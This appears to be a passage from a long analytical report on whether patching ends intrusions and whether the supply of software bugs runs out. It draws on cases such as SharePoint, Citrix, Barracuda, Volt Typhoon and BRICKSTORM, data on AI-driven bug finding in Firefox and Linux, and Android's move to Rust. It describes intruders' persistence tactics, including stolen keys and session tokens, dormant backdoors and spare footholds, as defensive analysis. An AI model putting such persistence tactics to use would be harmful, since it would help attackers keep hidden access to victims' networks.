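Automatic updates quickly deliver patches to people who would otherwise never install them, but they can spread a mistake just as quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A software maker can limit this risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first and stopping if they fail. However, the last machines to receive the update then stay vulnerable for longer, which matters much more now that exploits take four days instead of months.

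Companies that can't patch immediately can limit who can reach the vulnerable machine. PaperCut told its customers to take their servers off the public internet or restrict access to trusted addresses, even if they had seen nothing suspicious. This protects against an exploit even when nobody understands how it works, but staff who work from home may also lose access.

A web application firewall is less disruptive. It blocks incoming requests that look like attacks, and the company that runs it can protect thousands of websites with one new rule. Cloudflare's firewall stopped the PaperCut attacker at least once. But a firewall can only block attacks it recognises, and an attacker whose AI agents rewrite failed exploits can keep trying new versions. PHP's developers describe updating as the only complete fix.

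For old PHP servers and other unsupported products, a filter meant to be temporary may be the only protection for years. Neither a filter nor a patch undoes an earlier break-in. By the time GreyNoise published its account, the PaperCut attacker had harvested credentials from 280 of the 440 servers.

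## Access that survives the patch

The credentials stolen in the PaperCut campaign keep working after the patch until someone changes them. Premise 4, that patching the bug ends the access, therefore holds only for an intruder who has to exploit the bug on every visit.

### What an intruder takes and leaves

The simplest way for an intruder to return is to pose as a legitimate user, as the intruder at the accounting firm did with a copied password. A session token is data that a website gives a browser after a login, so that the user doesn't have to type the password on every page. Anyone who copies the token can act as that user without knowing the password. A signing key can be even more useful. A server uses it to check that data came from the server itself, so a thief who has the key can forge data that the server will accept. A patch for the original bug doesn't change the password,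 token or key, because all three are working parts of the system.

An intruder can also leave a hidden program, or backdoor, that runs each time the machine starts. Intruders often use the first machine to reach others. If an intruder finds an administrator's password on a firewall and uses it to enter the file server, patching the firewall doesn't remove the intruder's access to the file server.

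Removing an intruder is harder than installing a patch, because the company has to find everything the intruder took or left behind, and only the intruder knows the full list.

### SharePoint's keys and Citrix's sessions

In July 2025, attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents inside an organisation. The attacks affected only servers that customers ran themselves, not Microsoft's hosted version. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to July 7. Within about two weeks, Microsoft had released full fixes for every supported version, including a second round because the first could be bypassed.

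Within two weeks, attackers had copied many servers' machine keys, a type of signing key. Researchers estimated that several hundred or more organisations were affected, according to CRN's *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks*. One group also installed backdoors and scheduled tasks that would let it back in after the victim patched the original flaw. From July 18 it deployed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

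CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told organisations to change the keys, install the update, change the keys again and restart the web server. The first change shuts out anyone who already has a key, and the second presumably covers keys stolen before the update took effect. These steps could still fail, because some of the intruders' hidden modules would load again at the restart unless someone removed them by hand first.

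A year later, attackers were stealing SharePoint machine keys again, through newer bugs. CISA (2026) now advised organisations to hunt for key-stealing programs before changing the keys, because a program left in place could copy the new ones.

The Citrix case of 2023 had a simpler remedy. Many organisations use Citrix's NetScaler devices to manage remote logins, and a bug in them let attackers steal session tokens, which also got them past any second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. Citrix released a patch on October 10, but Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023) dates the first exploitation to late August. Citrix told Cybersecurity Dive that it had found the bug itself and had seen no sign of an exploit when it released the patch, so customers had little reason to look for intruders.

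Mandiant then found attackers getting into organisations that had already installed the patch. Affiliates of LockBit, a ransomware group, were among those using stolen sessions, according to an Australian Cyber Security Centre advisory (2023). An administrator could invalidate every stolen token by ending all sessions on the device, but everybody would then have to log in again.

That didn't undo whatever an attacker had done with a token in September. Mandiant found no records on the devices that would show who had exploited the bug, so customers couldn't rule out a break-in. Mandiant suggested changing passwords as a precaution and rebuilding any device that contained a backdoor.

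### Barracuda's mail appliances

Suspected Chinese spies began exploiting a bug in Barracuda's email-screening appliances in October 2022, according to *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023). Barracuda discovered the intrusions seven months later, on May 19, 2023, and began sending out patches on May 21.

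The spies responded almost at once, and by May 22 they had begun altering their backdoors so that the clean-up would fail. Over the next two days they stepped up their activity against victims in at least 16 countries. About a week after Barracuda announced the bug, they started installing another backdoor, Depthcharge, apparently concentrating on the victims they valued most. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Mandiant found it on about 2.6% of the compromised devices and thought that a limited set of high-value targets was still at risk.

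On June 6, Barracuda again advised affected customers to replace their appliances. The FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) went further in August, telling customers to remove all the appliances. It also told them to replace every password and certificate that had been on one, because the spies would still have those after the appliance was replaced.

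Barracuda is an imperfect test of the premise because some of the later access may have come through the original vulnerability. The FBI called the patches ineffective and considered the affected appliances still vulnerable to the exploit.

### Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) concludes that the group wants to be able to disrupt power, water, transport and communications in a crisis or war. The group therefore has to keep its access for years without doing much with it.

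The group usually gets in through a bug in a firewall, router or similar device, then relies mainly on valid passwords. CISA and its partner agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. Passwords expire and staff leave, so the group returns to steal new passwords. At one organisation it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

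US authorities have disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide the origin of its connections. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group built a replacement. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used this second network to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The disruption didn't change the passwords the group had stolen. However, continued activity doesn't prove that old footholds survived, because some of it must come from new break-ins.

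An operation that US authorities disrupted in August 2026 had lasted even longer. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, reports that its tools let attackers enter sensitive networks undetected for more than eight years. That period covers the whole operation, and the attackers may have spent much less time inside any one network.

The best figures on how long intruders keep access come from BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies installed at American law firms, technology companies and online software providers. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) found in *Another BRICKSTORM* that the spies went undetected for 393 days on average. They favoured appliances that can't run ordinary security software. They typically worked through one copy of the backdoor and kept two or more compromised appliances in reserve.

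After one victim began its investigation, the spies installed a new copy of the backdoor, set to stay silent until a date months away. The company would have been wrong to declare itself clean a few weeks later. In several other cases, the backdoor was gone by the time investigators arrived, and they found it only in old backups. Google warned that companies could keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*.

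BRICKSTORM is better evidence about footholds than about exploits. The spies used a zero-day in at least one case, but in many others the records of the break-in had expired before anyone looked, and some of those intrusions may have started with a stolen password.

| Case | Time until the fix or discovery | What could outlast a patch | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint, 2025 | About two weeks | Machine keys and hidden modules | Removing the modules and changing the keys |
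| Citrix, 2023 | About six weeks | Session tokens | Ending all sessions and changing passwords |
| Barracuda, 2023 | Seven months | Backdoors, passwords and certificates | Replacing the appliance and everything secret on it |
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years at some victims | Valid passwords, renewed by further theft | Finding the group at each victim and changing the passwords |
| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | 393 days on average | Backdoors on several appliances | Searching every appliance and old backups |

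In all five cases, patching alone could leave the intruder inside, so premise 4 is false as a general rule. But these cases are famous because the intruders stayed or tried to, so they don't show how often a typical exploit leads to lasting access.

### How long intruders go undetected

The figure people usually quote for how long intruders go undetected comes from Mandiant's own investigations. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and don't need an exploit to get in.

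A news article reposted by Fixed Intel puts the median at 146 days in 2015 and 10 days in 2023, so the rise over the last two years has reversed only a small part of the long-term improvement.

Mandiant attributes the latest rise in the median largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it observed in 2025, up from 8%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. That shift would raise the median even if no intruder had become better at hiding.

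The median also doesn't measure how long access from an exploit lasts, because exploits accounted for only 32% of intrusions, though they were the most common way in.

### What the median leaves out

Mandiant's figures include only intrusions that somebody has found. Unlike spies, ransomware groups have a reason to reveal themselves, because they must contact the victim to get paid. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attackers, so the time undetected in those cases partly depends on how long the attackers chose to wait.

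A made-up example shows how the median can mislead. Suppose 100 intruders break in. Forty are extortionists, who reveal themselves after 10 days, and 60 are spies. Defenders find 10 of the spies after a year and never find the other 50. The median time to detection for the 50 detected cases is 10 days, although half the intruders are still inside.

Now suppose that defenders improve and find another 40 spies, each after two years. This better detection raises the median of the detected cases from 10 days to a year, which makes the defenders look worse. The small rise in Mandiant's median could likewise mean that spies are hiding for longer or that defenders are finding more of them.

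Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so an investigator who finds a year-old intrusion may not be able to tell when it began. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* describes a report by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, which found that the group was still attacking American utilities through 2025. Many of its intrusions may never be discovered. Nobody can say how many intruders remain undetected, so it would also be wrong to assume that most networks contain one.

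### What it takes to keep a foothold

Attackers value a foothold because it can turn a few days' use of a bug into years of access. It can also help them find new bugs. Some of the BRICKSTORM spies downloaded their victims' source code, and Yoder and colleagues think data from such companies could help the spies develop more zero-days.

A foothold sits on the victim's computer, where somebody may notice it, whereas an attacker can keep a secret bug safely on their own. Volt Typhoon reduced this risk by using the victims' own administration tools and, in some cases, may have used stolen accounts only during working hours. Such caution also limits what an intruder can do, and each return to steal new passwords is another chance to be discovered.

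Spare footholds help an intruder survive an eviction attempt but make discovery more likely. Suppose an intruder has three, and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 10% for a single foothold. But if each foothold also has an independent 10% chance of attracting attention in a given year, the chance that at least one does is also 27%, and investigators who find one can then search for the others.

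Defenders who change passwords and keys regularly can also shut out a thief by accident. These changes work less well against backdoors, which can collect the new passwords. Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy removes most backdoors, but a company can't rebuild every machine every few months, and a backup made during the intrusion may contain the backdoor.

Many criminals don't need long-lasting access. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, and the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Long-lasting access matters most to spies and groups preparing for sabotage, who are also the most willing to work to stay hidden.

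### AI and eviction

Intruders already use AI to help them collect what they need to establish footholds. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes a program that checked victims' computers for AI tools and used them to search for useful files. According to Mandiant's longer report, the program was looking for access tokens for services where programmers store code. But Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, doesn't consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025 and attributes most of them to ordinary human and system failures.

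The PaperCut campaign is stronger evidence that AI can gain footholds quickly and at scale. It doesn't show that AI helps an intruder stay hidden, because GreyNoise was already watching the attacker's server.

Organisations themselves detected 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43% a year earlier. Mandiant says security teams already use AI to do more work, but it doesn't credit AI with this improvement. AI could plausibly help a great deal with detection, because it can read far more logs than a human team and compare each login with the user's normal habits. That would be useful against a group like Volt Typhoon, whose activity looks much like an administrator's.

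AI would help less against BRICKSTORM unless companies also changed which logs they keep and for how long. The spies chose appliances that security teams seldom monitor, and stayed long past the usual 90-day retention period for logs. Mandiant recommends sending logs from such devices to central storage and keeping them for much longer, which would let people and AI tools search them.

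## Whether the supply of bugs runs out

An intruder who loses both the bug and the foothold needs a new bug to get back in. Premise 5 is that new bugs become scarce as defenders remove the existing ones. Researchers disagreed about this long before AI models could read code.

### Milk or wine

If defenders are using up a program's bugs, people should find fewer each year. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla used a public vulnerability database to look for such a decline in several operating systems. He couldn't rule out that people had kept finding bugs at a constant rate for years.

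Whether the supply of bugs runs out matters because publishing a bug also helps attackers, as it did in the attacks on PaperCut's customers. That harm is easier to accept if each fix makes the next bug noticeably harder to find. If there are too many bugs for fixes to have that effect, each fix only removes one bug that an attacker might never have found.

Two years later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter did find a decline. *Milk or Wine* (2006) examined OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security reviews, and traced each of 140 vulnerabilities to the version in which the faulty code first appeared. About 61% of the lines of code hadn't changed since the first version studied, and 62% of the vulnerabilities were already in that version. Over seven and a half years, people reported these old bugs less and less often, but the decline was slow. The bugs had a median lifetime of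 at least 2.6 years.

Both results can be right. Rescorla didn't detect a decline, but there may have been one, and he had less precise information about when each bug entered the code. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, because few projects review their code so carefully.

Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. If researchers get bored with old code and move on to newer code, reports fall even though the bugs remain. AI tools now let people search old code again with little effort, and Anthropic's Mythos found a bug in OpenBSD too.

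### Bugs that enter and bugs that leave

Even a perfect search of today's code wouldn't end the supply, because programmers keep adding bugs. Suppose they add i bugs a year, and defenders remove the existing ones at a rate r. The stock of bugs, N, then settles at the level where as many leave as enter:

N = i / r

If programmers add 100 bugs a year and defenders remove them at a rate of 10% a year, the stock settles at 1,000 and the average bug survives for ten years. If AI makes removal ten times faster, the stock settles at 100 and the average bug survives for one year. If AI-written code also triples the number of new bugs, the stock settles at 300, which is still far below 1,000. The stock reaches zero only if programmers stop adding bugs.

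In the example without extra bugs from AI-written code, faster tools raise the rate of fixes only temporarily. Defenders start by fixing 100 bugs a year, the same number that programmers add. When the faster tools arrive, the rate jumps to 1,000 a year because the stock of bugs has not yet shrunk. It falls to about 430 after one year and eventually returns to 100. By then, the program contains a tenth as many bugs as it did at the start.

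Attackers search the same stock of bugs. If their tools also become ten times faster, they at first find new bugs at ten times the old rate. Once the stock has fallen to a tenth, they find new bugs at the old rate again, because they are searching ten times as fast for a tenth as many. In this model, attackers never run out of new bugs. But each bug now lasts only a tenth as long before defenders remove it, so at any moment attackers hold a tenth as many as before.

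Finding a bug is only part of removing it. Suppose defenders take ten years on average to find a bug, and makers and users take another year to fix it and install the patch. The average bug is then open for 11 years. Finding bugs ten times faster cuts this to two years, so the stock of open bugs falls to 18% of its old level, instead of the 10% it would reach if patching also sped up tenfold. On a server that never gets updates, the stock doesn't fall at all, and attackers learn about more of the bugs every year.

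### Why the last bugs cost the most

Some bugs are harder for fuzzers to find than others, though the stock model treats them all as equally easy. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk tested fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines, but finding more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines. For example, each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines.

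This happens because some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose a fuzzer needs one hour on average to hit the first bug, two hours for the second, four for the third, and so on. The eleventh takes about 1,000 hours. A defender with 1,000 machines can find roughly the first 11 bugs in an hour, but needs about 2,000 machines to find the twelfth in the same time.

An attacker who holds the twentieth bug, perhaps through luck or unusual skill, is fairly safe from rediscovery, since a defender would need about half a million hours of fuzzing to hit it. Once defenders have fixed the easy bugs, attackers who want a new one have to look for a hard-to-find one. A criminal group would probably give up before an intelligence agency did, so the supply can run out for some attackers and not for others.

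Böhme and Falk studied fuzzers, which try inputs more or less at random. Language models may follow a different pattern because they reason about the code, but the limited evidence on them also points to diminishing returns. In AISLE's experiment with cheap models, four attempts found only about one and a half times as many bugs as one attempt.

A new type of tool can also make hard-to-find bugs easy to find. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a bug in the browser's table layout code. A very short test could trigger it by building an enormous table, yet fuzzers had missed it for years. Two of the other published bugs were 15 and 20 years old.

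Bugs that no existing tool can find accumulate in a program. If programmers add ten a year, a 20-year-old program contains 200. When a new model can recognise that type of bug, all 200 become available to whoever uses the model first, so the supply available to an attacker can grow suddenly without any change to the code.

The same is true of bugs that people know about but can't exploit, like the PHP bugs that nobody fixed in 2024. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI released to selected researchers in November. The model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released earlier the same year, had written exploits for 166 with the same setup, so the number rose almost sixfold. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6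 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), these exploits are for privilege escalation, so they mostly help somebody who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it.

### When both sides search harder

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra searching by both sides helps attackers at first, because defenders are unlikely to have found the same bugs. It helps defenders later, but it isn't clear from the model how much later, and it could be very late. If a program has 100 bugs and each side independently finds 99% of them, the attacker still has a 63% chance of holding at least one that the defender missed. The chance falls to about 10% only when each side finds 99.9%.

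Defenders do better if an attack needs more than one type of bug, as attacks on Firefox usually do. Suppose 50 of the bugs are in the code that draws web pages and 50 are in the isolation around that code, and an attacker needs one of each. At 99%, the attacker's chance of having both falls to about 15%. Searching therefore helps defenders sooner in software with several layers of protection.

This calculation assumes that the number of bugs is fixed, that the two sides improve in step, and that a bug disappears as soon as the defender finds it. None of these assumptions fits real software well. The first is wrong because new code adds bugs. The second was wrong for Firefox in April 2026, when Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview and the public didn't, which favoured the defender. The third is wrong for most open-source projects, since nearly 4,500 of the bugs Anthropic had reported still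 had no known patch by November.

Lohn and Jackson's 2022 report goes further and also considers how patches are written and installed. They built simple mathematical models of several stages of an attack and changed the inputs to represent better technology. They found that progress in discovering vulnerabilities could help attackers more than defenders. In their models, automating exploit writing also helped attackers more than automating patch writing helped defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either kind of automation.

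Installation speed matters a great deal. Suppose a company takes ten days to write a patch and its customers take 40 days on average to install it. Writing patches twice as fast would save five days, while installing them twice as fast would save 20.

The two models differ on who gains from better bug-finding because they describe different conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage requires defenders to search almost everything and repair what they find. Lohn and Jackson's warning applies when bugs are found faster than they are repaired, as has usually been the case in 2026. Software is most likely to reach the later stage first if its maker has plenty of engineers and updates users automatically. Firefox comes close to that description.

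### Firefox after the first sweep

In February 2026, Mozilla's security team scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code with Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the scan produced 112 distinct reports, and the team confirmed 22 of them as security bugs. Fourteen were of high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity bugs Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Two months later, Mythos Preview found 271 bugs in Firefox.

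Mozilla credits the increase to both a better model and its own improvements in how it runs the models, including a system that tests each suspected bug and discards those it can't reproduce. Many copies of the system searched different files at once. Even with Opus 4.6, this system found many bugs that earlier searches had missed.

The team fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Roughly 345 came from the AI system, 41 from outsiders, and the rest from fuzzing and other methods. The stock model predicts such a jump when faster tools are applied to a full stock of bugs.

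Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, took the results as a sign that the supply of bugs will run out, claiming that the defects are finite. That is true of any fixed program, but a finite number can still be very large. In Mozilla's experience, Mythos Preview could find every type of bug that a human expert could, and it hadn't found any that the best experts couldn't have found. Holley's more useful argument is that people design software like Firefox in separate parts so that they can understand it, which limits how obscure its bugs can be. If he is right, no future model will uncover a large new set of bugs that today's models can't recognise.

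Mozilla's engineers were more cautious two weeks later. They wrote that they hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs and were still scanning selected files and functions.

Later releases support their caution:

| When | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 a month | Security bugs fixed |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | Security bugs fixed |
| April 2026 | 423 | Security bugs fixed |
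| Late September 2026 | 76 | Vulnerabilities fixed in one update |
| October 27, 2026 | 167 | CVE entries for Firefox 159 |
| Early November 2026 | 81 | New high-severity bugs found with GPT-6 Cyber |

The September figure comes from Antipov (2026), *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, and the October figure from Security NEXT (2026), *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*.

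Firefox 159 had 167 CVE entries, fewer than half the 354 that Firefox 150, the April release with the 271 bugs, would have had if each bug had been published separately. Firefox 150 actually had only 41 entries, because three of them were bundles that together contained 316 bugs. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla has since stopped bundling, so the apparent fourfold increase from 41 to 167 reflects a change in how bugs are counted.

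Even the corrected comparison overstates the decline, because Mozilla moved to a faster release schedule in September and each release now contains fewer weeks of work. The September update and Firefox 159 came out within a month of each other and together fixed at least 243 bugs. That is well below April's 423 but about ten times the monthly rate in 2025.

The bugs don't seem to be getting less serious either. Mozilla rated 66% of the 271 Mythos bugs as high severity, and 65% of the bugs in Firefox 159. If defenders were finding and fixing the worst bugs first, this share should fall. However, Mozilla rates most memory errors as high severity without checking whether anyone could exploit them, so the share might stay level even if the bugs were becoming less dangerous.

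The 81 bugs that GPT-6 Cyber found are a harder test of Holley's claim, because Mozilla had already been scanning Firefox with leading models for about nine months. The model also showed that 30 known bugs were more serious than people had thought. These results suggest that even a very thorough search by one company's models can leave dozens of serious bugs for the next model. They don't prove Holley wrong, since Mythos Preview could have missed bugs that it was capable of finding, and programmers may have introduced some of the 81 after April.

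Firefox probably has fewer bugs than it did in April, because its engineers have fixed well over 600 since then and have no obvious reason to be adding them at anything like that rate. Nobody knows how many it had to begin with. A fair test of whether the supply is running out would be to rerun the same model on the same parts of the code, with the same amount of computing, and count only bugs that were already there during the first search. If it found far fewer bugs than the first time, that would show that most of the bugs that model could find had already been fixed, but not how many a stronger model could still find.

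### Linux and the BPF subsystem

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a less favourable case than Firefox because it is so large. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that it has more than 40 million lines of code. Developers used to fix about 500 CVE entries per release. That number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2, and Tom's Hardware expected more than 2,000 with version 7.3.

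Tom's Hardware attributes the rise in CVE entries mainly to people using AI to find bugs, not to worse code. Many of the bugs are minor or are in obscure drivers that few people use. Some other reports describe bugs that don't exist. A fourfold increase in CVE entries therefore doesn't mean there are four times as many bugs that an attacker would want.

Maintainers have also reduced the supply of bugs by deleting code. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that they deleted old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an outdated type of digital phone line. This removed dozens of known vulnerabilities, along with any that nobody had found. Deletion is the one method that works equally well on easy and hard bugs, but maintainers can use it only when hardly anyone needs the code.

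The most encouraging news from Linux is about BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs for tasks such as monitoring network traffic. On November 8, Linux's lead developer, Linus Torvalds, passed on a report from BPF's maintainer that fixes were now outpacing new bug reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that Torvalds thinks most other areas haven't reached that point, but that the situation may be starting to improve.

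BPF's maintainers are evidently working through their backlog, which supports premise 2. It supports premise 5 less strongly, because a backlog contains only reported bugs. If fixes outpace reports because searchers are finding fewer bugs, the supply may be shrinking. But if the only reason is that AI has made repairs faster, there could be as many undiscovered bugs as before. Torvalds doesn't give the number of reports over time, which would help distinguish these explanations.

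### What 100,000 CVE entries can show

The public CVE catalogue shows the same surge across all software. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in mid-November that the year's entries had passed 100,000. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert*, puts the count at more than double the 2025 figure.

Most of the acceleration is recent. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerability data, counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. If the two counts are comparable, roughly 42,000 more followed in the next two and a half months, or about 17,000 a month. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a social media post claiming that in a single month people had found 3% of all critical bugs ever recorded. Since the catalogue dates from 1999, that would be about ten times an average month's share.

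It is tempting to conclude that the supply must be endless, but the same count could come from a supply that is nearly exhausted. Imagine two programs to which nobody adds any code. One has 1,000 bugs and the other has 100,000. Searchers get better tools every year, and find this many bugs in each:

| Year | Found in either program | Left in the smaller stock | Left in the larger stock |
|---|---|---|---|
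| 1 | 20 | 980 | 99,980 |
| 2 | 49 | 931 | 99,931 |
| 3 | 93 | 838 | 99,838 |
| 4 | 168 | 670 | 99,670 |
| 5 | 268 | 402 | 99,402 |

For five years, the two programs have identical, rising records of bugs found. By then, 60% of the first program's bugs are gone, compared with 0.6% of the second's. If the tools then stop improving, the first program yields about 161 bugs in the sixth year, while the second yields about as many as before. The difference shows only when the search stays the same for a while, and AI tools haven't gone more than a few months without changing.

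Changes in record-keeping add to the problem. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the total even if nobody finds more bugs. Mozilla's decision to stop bundling had the same effect. The total can also omit bugs, because, as Braun and Kerschbaumer point out, companies don't have to request a number for those they find in their own products. They conclude that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. In *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (2026), James Wilson complains that some updates now contain up to 1,000 fixes, but customers can't tell from the total how many of those bugs an attacker could exploit.

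The age of the bugs, which Ozment and Schechter collected by hand for OpenBSD, would be better evidence. If most of the 100,000 bugs were years old, defenders would be reducing an old supply, but if most were in recent code, programmers would be replenishing it. The published examples from Firefox, Chrome and PHP are mostly old, but people tend to publicise old bugs because they make better stories.

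### Bugs in AI-written code

In the long run, the supply of bugs depends as much on the introduction of new ones as on the removal of old ones. AI now writes a large and growing share of new code, so its error rate strongly affects that supply.

Early measurements found that AI coding assistants often wrote insecure code. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot on 89 tasks in which a programmer could easily make a security mistake. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable.

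Over four years, language models have improved more at writing working programs than at writing secure ones. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write 392 small server applications and then attacked the results. The researchers could exploit about half of the programs that worked correctly. The security company Veracode (2025) tested more than 100 models in its *GenAI Code Security Report* and found security flaws in 45% of the samples. Newer and larger models wrote better code, but it was not noticeably safer.

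These figures don't measure the error rate of AI-written code in general, because the researchers chose tasks that invite security mistakes and the first two studies had no human programmers doing the same tasks for comparison. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) compared 58 students writing a program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant made serious security mistakes at most 10% more often. All of these studies used models that are now out of date, and today's models are much better at recognising bugs, including their own.

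The amount of code may matter more than the error rate. If AI halves the number of bugs per line but programmers produce six times as many lines, they add three times as many bugs. In the stock model, removing bugs ten times faster would then leave three tenths of the old stock. If removal became only three times faster, the stock wouldn't shrink.

AI-written code may also be harder to search for bugs. Holley's argument that the bugs are finite and findable depends on people being able to understand the software, and he warns in a footnote that AI could undermine that understanding. Jørgenrud interviewed a professor at the Norwegian university NTNU who similarly warns against taking humans out of software development.

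On the other hand, the same tools can check new code before anyone uses it. Mozilla said in May that it planned to scan each change as its programmers submit it, as Google already does for V8. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that checking a small change is easier than searching an entire program. If such checks caught two thirds of new bugs, they would cancel out a threefold increase in the number that programmers write. They would also protect the machines that patches reach late or never, because a bug removed before release doesn't need a patch.

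## Memory-safe languages and hardening

Checking each change before release still means looking for bugs one at a time. Developers can instead deal with a whole class of bugs at once, either by using a programming language that makes a certain mistake nearly impossible or by changing the system so that the mistake no longer helps an attacker. Premise 5 could then hold for that class even if nobody finds every bug in it.

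### Memory errors and how Rust prevents them

Suppose a program stores a list of five names and a user requests the sixth. C and C++, the older languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, don't automatically check the request against the length of the list. The program reads whatever comes next in memory, which might be a zero or part of a password. If the program writes a sixth name instead, it overwrites other data, and an attacker who can choose what it writes may be able to take control of the program.

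Another common memory error is using space after the program has finished with it. Suppose the program deletes the guest list and reuses the space for a list of staff who may open the safe. If another part of the program still has the old address and uses it to add a guest, that guest goes on the staff list and can open the safe.

Rust prevents code from reading past the end of a list by recording the list's length and checking each request against it. If code asks for the sixth item in a list of five, the program stops, so the mistake causes a crash but doesn't expose other data in memory.

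Rust prevents the second error through ownership. Every piece of data has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when that owner no longer exists. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects any code in which a borrower could outlast the owner. These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down.

Some tasks in Rust, such as controlling hardware directly, need code that the compiler can't fully check. Programmers put this code in sections marked "unsafe" and are responsible for following Rust's safety rules there. Memory errors nearly always start in these sections, so reviewers know where to look.

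### Android's memory errors from 2019 to 2025

Google's Android has the longest record of what a memory-safe language can do. Memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (Ekwall, *Google Sees Drop in Memory Safety Bugs in Android as Code Matures*), then to below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

The number of memory errors in Android fell as well as their share, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share isn't only due to more reports of other bugs. If these numbers and the percentages count the same bugs, Android's total number of known bugs fell much less, from about 290 to about 200, and the number of other bugs roughly doubled. Researchers may have turned to other kinds of bug as memory errors became scarcer.

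Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of close to 1,000 per million for C and C++. One case is a tiny sample, but a true rate five times higher would still be about a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its bugs. Even if they have found only a tenth of them, the density would be 2 per million lines, about 500 times lower than for C and C++.

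Critics of Rust worry most about the unsafe sections, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe sections have so few vulnerabilities because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, programmers keep them small and separate, and reviewers examine them more closely.

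The one vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, an image-reading library that could write past the end of its memory. Google fixed it before any public release. An attacker couldn't have exploited it on most phones because Android's usual memory allocator, Scudo, puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, and a program that accesses one crashes. But Google doesn't yet require phone makers to use Scudo. Scudo's crash reports also didn't clearly show what had gone wrong, which slowed triage.

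### Whether old code becomes safer by itself

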